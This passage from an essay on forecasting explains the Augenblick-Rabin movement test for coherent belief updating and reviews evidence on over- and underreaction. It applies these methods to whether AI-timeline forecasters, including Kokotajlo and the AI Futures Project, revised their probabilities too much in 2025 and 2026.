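The same limits apply to forecasts that go back and forth. A forecast at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and one at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, so the round trip has at most a 58% chance. Ten round trips in a row have at most about a 0.5% chance.

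### The movement test

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test that works on any pattern of changes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

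The proof needs only one step of a forecast, from p to p′. A little algebra gives:

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

Since the forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, the right-hand side averages to zero. Excess movement is positive when probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, which happens when people move their forecasts too far and then have to reverse.

Here is the calculation for a forecast that starts at 40% and goes to 20%, 45% and 70%.

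| Change | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 0.0400 | 0.2400 | 0.1600 | 0.0800 |
| 20% to 45% | 0.0625 | 0.1600 | 0.2475 | −0.0875 |
| 45% to 70% | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.2100 | 0.0375 |
| Total | 0.165 | – | – | 0.03 |

So far, the forecaster has moved more than five times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify on average, but the question hasn't resolved yet. If the event happens, the last step from 70% to 100% will add 0.09, bringing total movement to 0.255. That is close to the total fall in uncertainty of 0.24, so the whole path will look ordinary. If the event doesn't happen, total movement will be 0.655, compared with the same 0.24 fall in uncertainty.

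A single forecast has to move a great deal before its movement is good evidence that the forecaster is updating incoherently. Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent forecast starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of its squared changes) above 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 21 changes of 25 percentage points each.

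You can never tell from a single path that a forecast moves too little. The forecaster whose 20% falls gradually to zero by the end of 2030 has total movement of only 0.01, against an uncertainty reduction of 0.16. In the futures where AI arrives, the total is much larger, between 0.64 and 0.90, and the average over all futures is exactly 0.16.

With many paths, these accidents average out. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave each piece of evidence a fifth too much weight. The test detected the error 10% of the time with ten paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. The paths have to be independent, so a hundred forecasts that all depend on the next language model would not work.

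The movement test misses some faults however many paths there are. A person who ignores half the news but reacts correctly to the rest will pass, because their later probabilities still equal their current one on average. Calibration can also miss faults that the movement test catches. Someone who remembers only the latest piece of evidence can be well calibrated, yet their beliefs will move far too much.

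### How people actually update

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament in which 3,408 people gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This seems to be a stable trait, since among people who updated more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting could inflate the figure, but the random errors needed to explain it would be implausibly large, about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, had excess movement of only about 5%, or 1% without the smallest trades.

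An average of 20% could hide opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment that separates them. It gave 500 people a simple task with a known right answer. Each person started at even odds between two possibilities and saw one signal, whose strength varied over 16 levels. People overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, with the switch where the correct answer was 64%, a Bayes factor of about 1.8. The weakest signals had about twice the effect they should have had.

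The results fit a simple curve. In natural logarithms, people act as if:

log of perceived Bayes factor = 0.88 × (log of true Bayes factor)^0.76

The table applies the curve to some of the timeline evidence from earlier sections. It assumes that people treat this evidence as they treated signals in the experiment, which nobody has tested.

| Evidence | True factor | Perceived factor | Correct belief, from even odds | Predicted belief |
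|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year, for medians 10 and 30 years away | 1.05 | 1.09 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| Non-arrival, for forecasts of 20% and 2% | 1.23 | 1.30 | 55% | 57% |
| The Olympiad gold, without a discount | 2 | 1.95 | 67% | 66% |
| Arrival, for forecasts of 20% and 2% | 10 | 5.3 | 91% | 84% |

Missed dates mostly fall in the range where people overreact. The error from a single missed date is small, but it would add up if someone repeated it with every minor piece of AI news.

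Experience reduced both errors in the experiment, but Augenblick and colleagues also found them in markets, where experts have money at stake. They used data from more than 20,000 sporting events and from options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used time to resolution as a proxy, since news is usually stronger evidence about tomorrow's outcome than about one months away. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Forecasts about AI in the 2030s are a long way from resolution, so if the pattern carries over, overreaction is the more likely error.

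In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that forecasters who made frequent, small updates were more accurate than those who made rare, large ones. They studied 515 forecasters and 481 questions from the same kind of geopolitical tournament. The two groups' average Brier scores were 0.292 and 0.432, on a scale of squared error that runs from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and moved by 11.

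Telling people to make smaller updates probably wouldn't make their forecasts more accurate. Small updates were mostly a sign that someone's first forecast was already good and needed little correction. People who updated often started with forecasts no better or worse than other people's, but their final forecasts were much better. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%. Training made people more accurate and their updates 12% smaller, but it taught them to start from base rates and combine sources, not to make smaller updates.

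That recalculation suggests that forecasters underreacted slightly, but the movement test found that the same forecasters moved too much, with nearly all the excess coming from people who made large updates. The two results may be compatible because they cover different periods. The recalculation used only each person's last forecast, often made when the answer was nearly known and the news was strong. The movement test included all of their updates, even those from the early months, when most news was weak.

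### Did AI forecasters overreact?

The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened three times in 2026, so critics could say that its forecasters overreact to the latest news. This criticism has some merit. Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward by about six months because a single model had impressed him, and people might give too much weight to a vivid impression whose value as evidence is uncertain.

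The published medians can't show whether forecasts move too much or too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values, however wild, can be very likely for a coherent person unless we know how uncertain that person was. Medians are even less constrained. Probabilities for a fixed date are more useful, and we can roughly reconstruct how Kokotajlo's probability of AI as good as top experts before 2028 changed over time.

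| When | Probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40% | A guess, given his median of 2028 for AGI |
| Earlier in 2026 | 10% | His published distribution |
| November 2026 | 50% | The middle of his group's range |

The movement so far is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, while uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. Whatever happens by the end of 2027, the last step from 50% to either 0% or 100% will add another 0.25, bringing the total to 0.50. That is about twice the 0.24 that a coherent forecaster would expect on average. But movement can't be negative, so a coherent forecaster could see a total at least that large up to 0.24/0.50 = 48% of the time.

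The limits on large changes are stricter here. A fall from 40% to 10% can have at most a 67% chance, and a rise from 10% to 50% at most 20%, so the whole sequence can have at most a 13% chance, which is somewhat suspicious. But if the forecast started at 30% and ended at 35%, the limit is 22%, and nobody knows which figures are right. People also discuss this path because it reversed, and out of dozens of forecasters, a few should have paths with a 13% chance even if all of them are coherent.

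The best defence is that the news supported moves in both directions. In 2025, the very fast progress that some had thought possible didn't happen. In 2026, time horizons grew quickly and METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Someone who reacted perfectly to those events would also have lengthened their timeline and then shortened it. Part of the change in December 2025 came from a new model of AI progress rather than from news. The averaging rule still applies to that part, because a forecaster shouldn't expect to find errors in one particular direction, but a forecaster who finds a real error should still correct it.

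Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that many of November's revisions were overdue. Both complaints could be right, since people may have overreacted to a series of weak signals in 2025 and then been slow to accept strong ones in 2026, which would fit the experiment's results. So far, though, the reversal is only weak evidence that the forecasters overreacted.

A better test would use a large set of dated probabilities on AI questions that have fixed wording and resolve at different times and for different reasons. If forecasters overreact, their low probabilities should later rise, and their high ones fall, more than the averaging rule allows. A hundred people forecasting the same milestone would provide little more evidence than one forecaster's path, because they all read the same news.

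A quicker check is to have forecasters state in advance how they would react, as on the crux form. Suppose someone had written in August 2026 that a finding like METR's would move them from 15% to 40%. If they then went to 60% in November, with no other news, they moved further than they had said they would. The comparison needs only one event, but it can't show whether the August prediction or the November update was the mistake.
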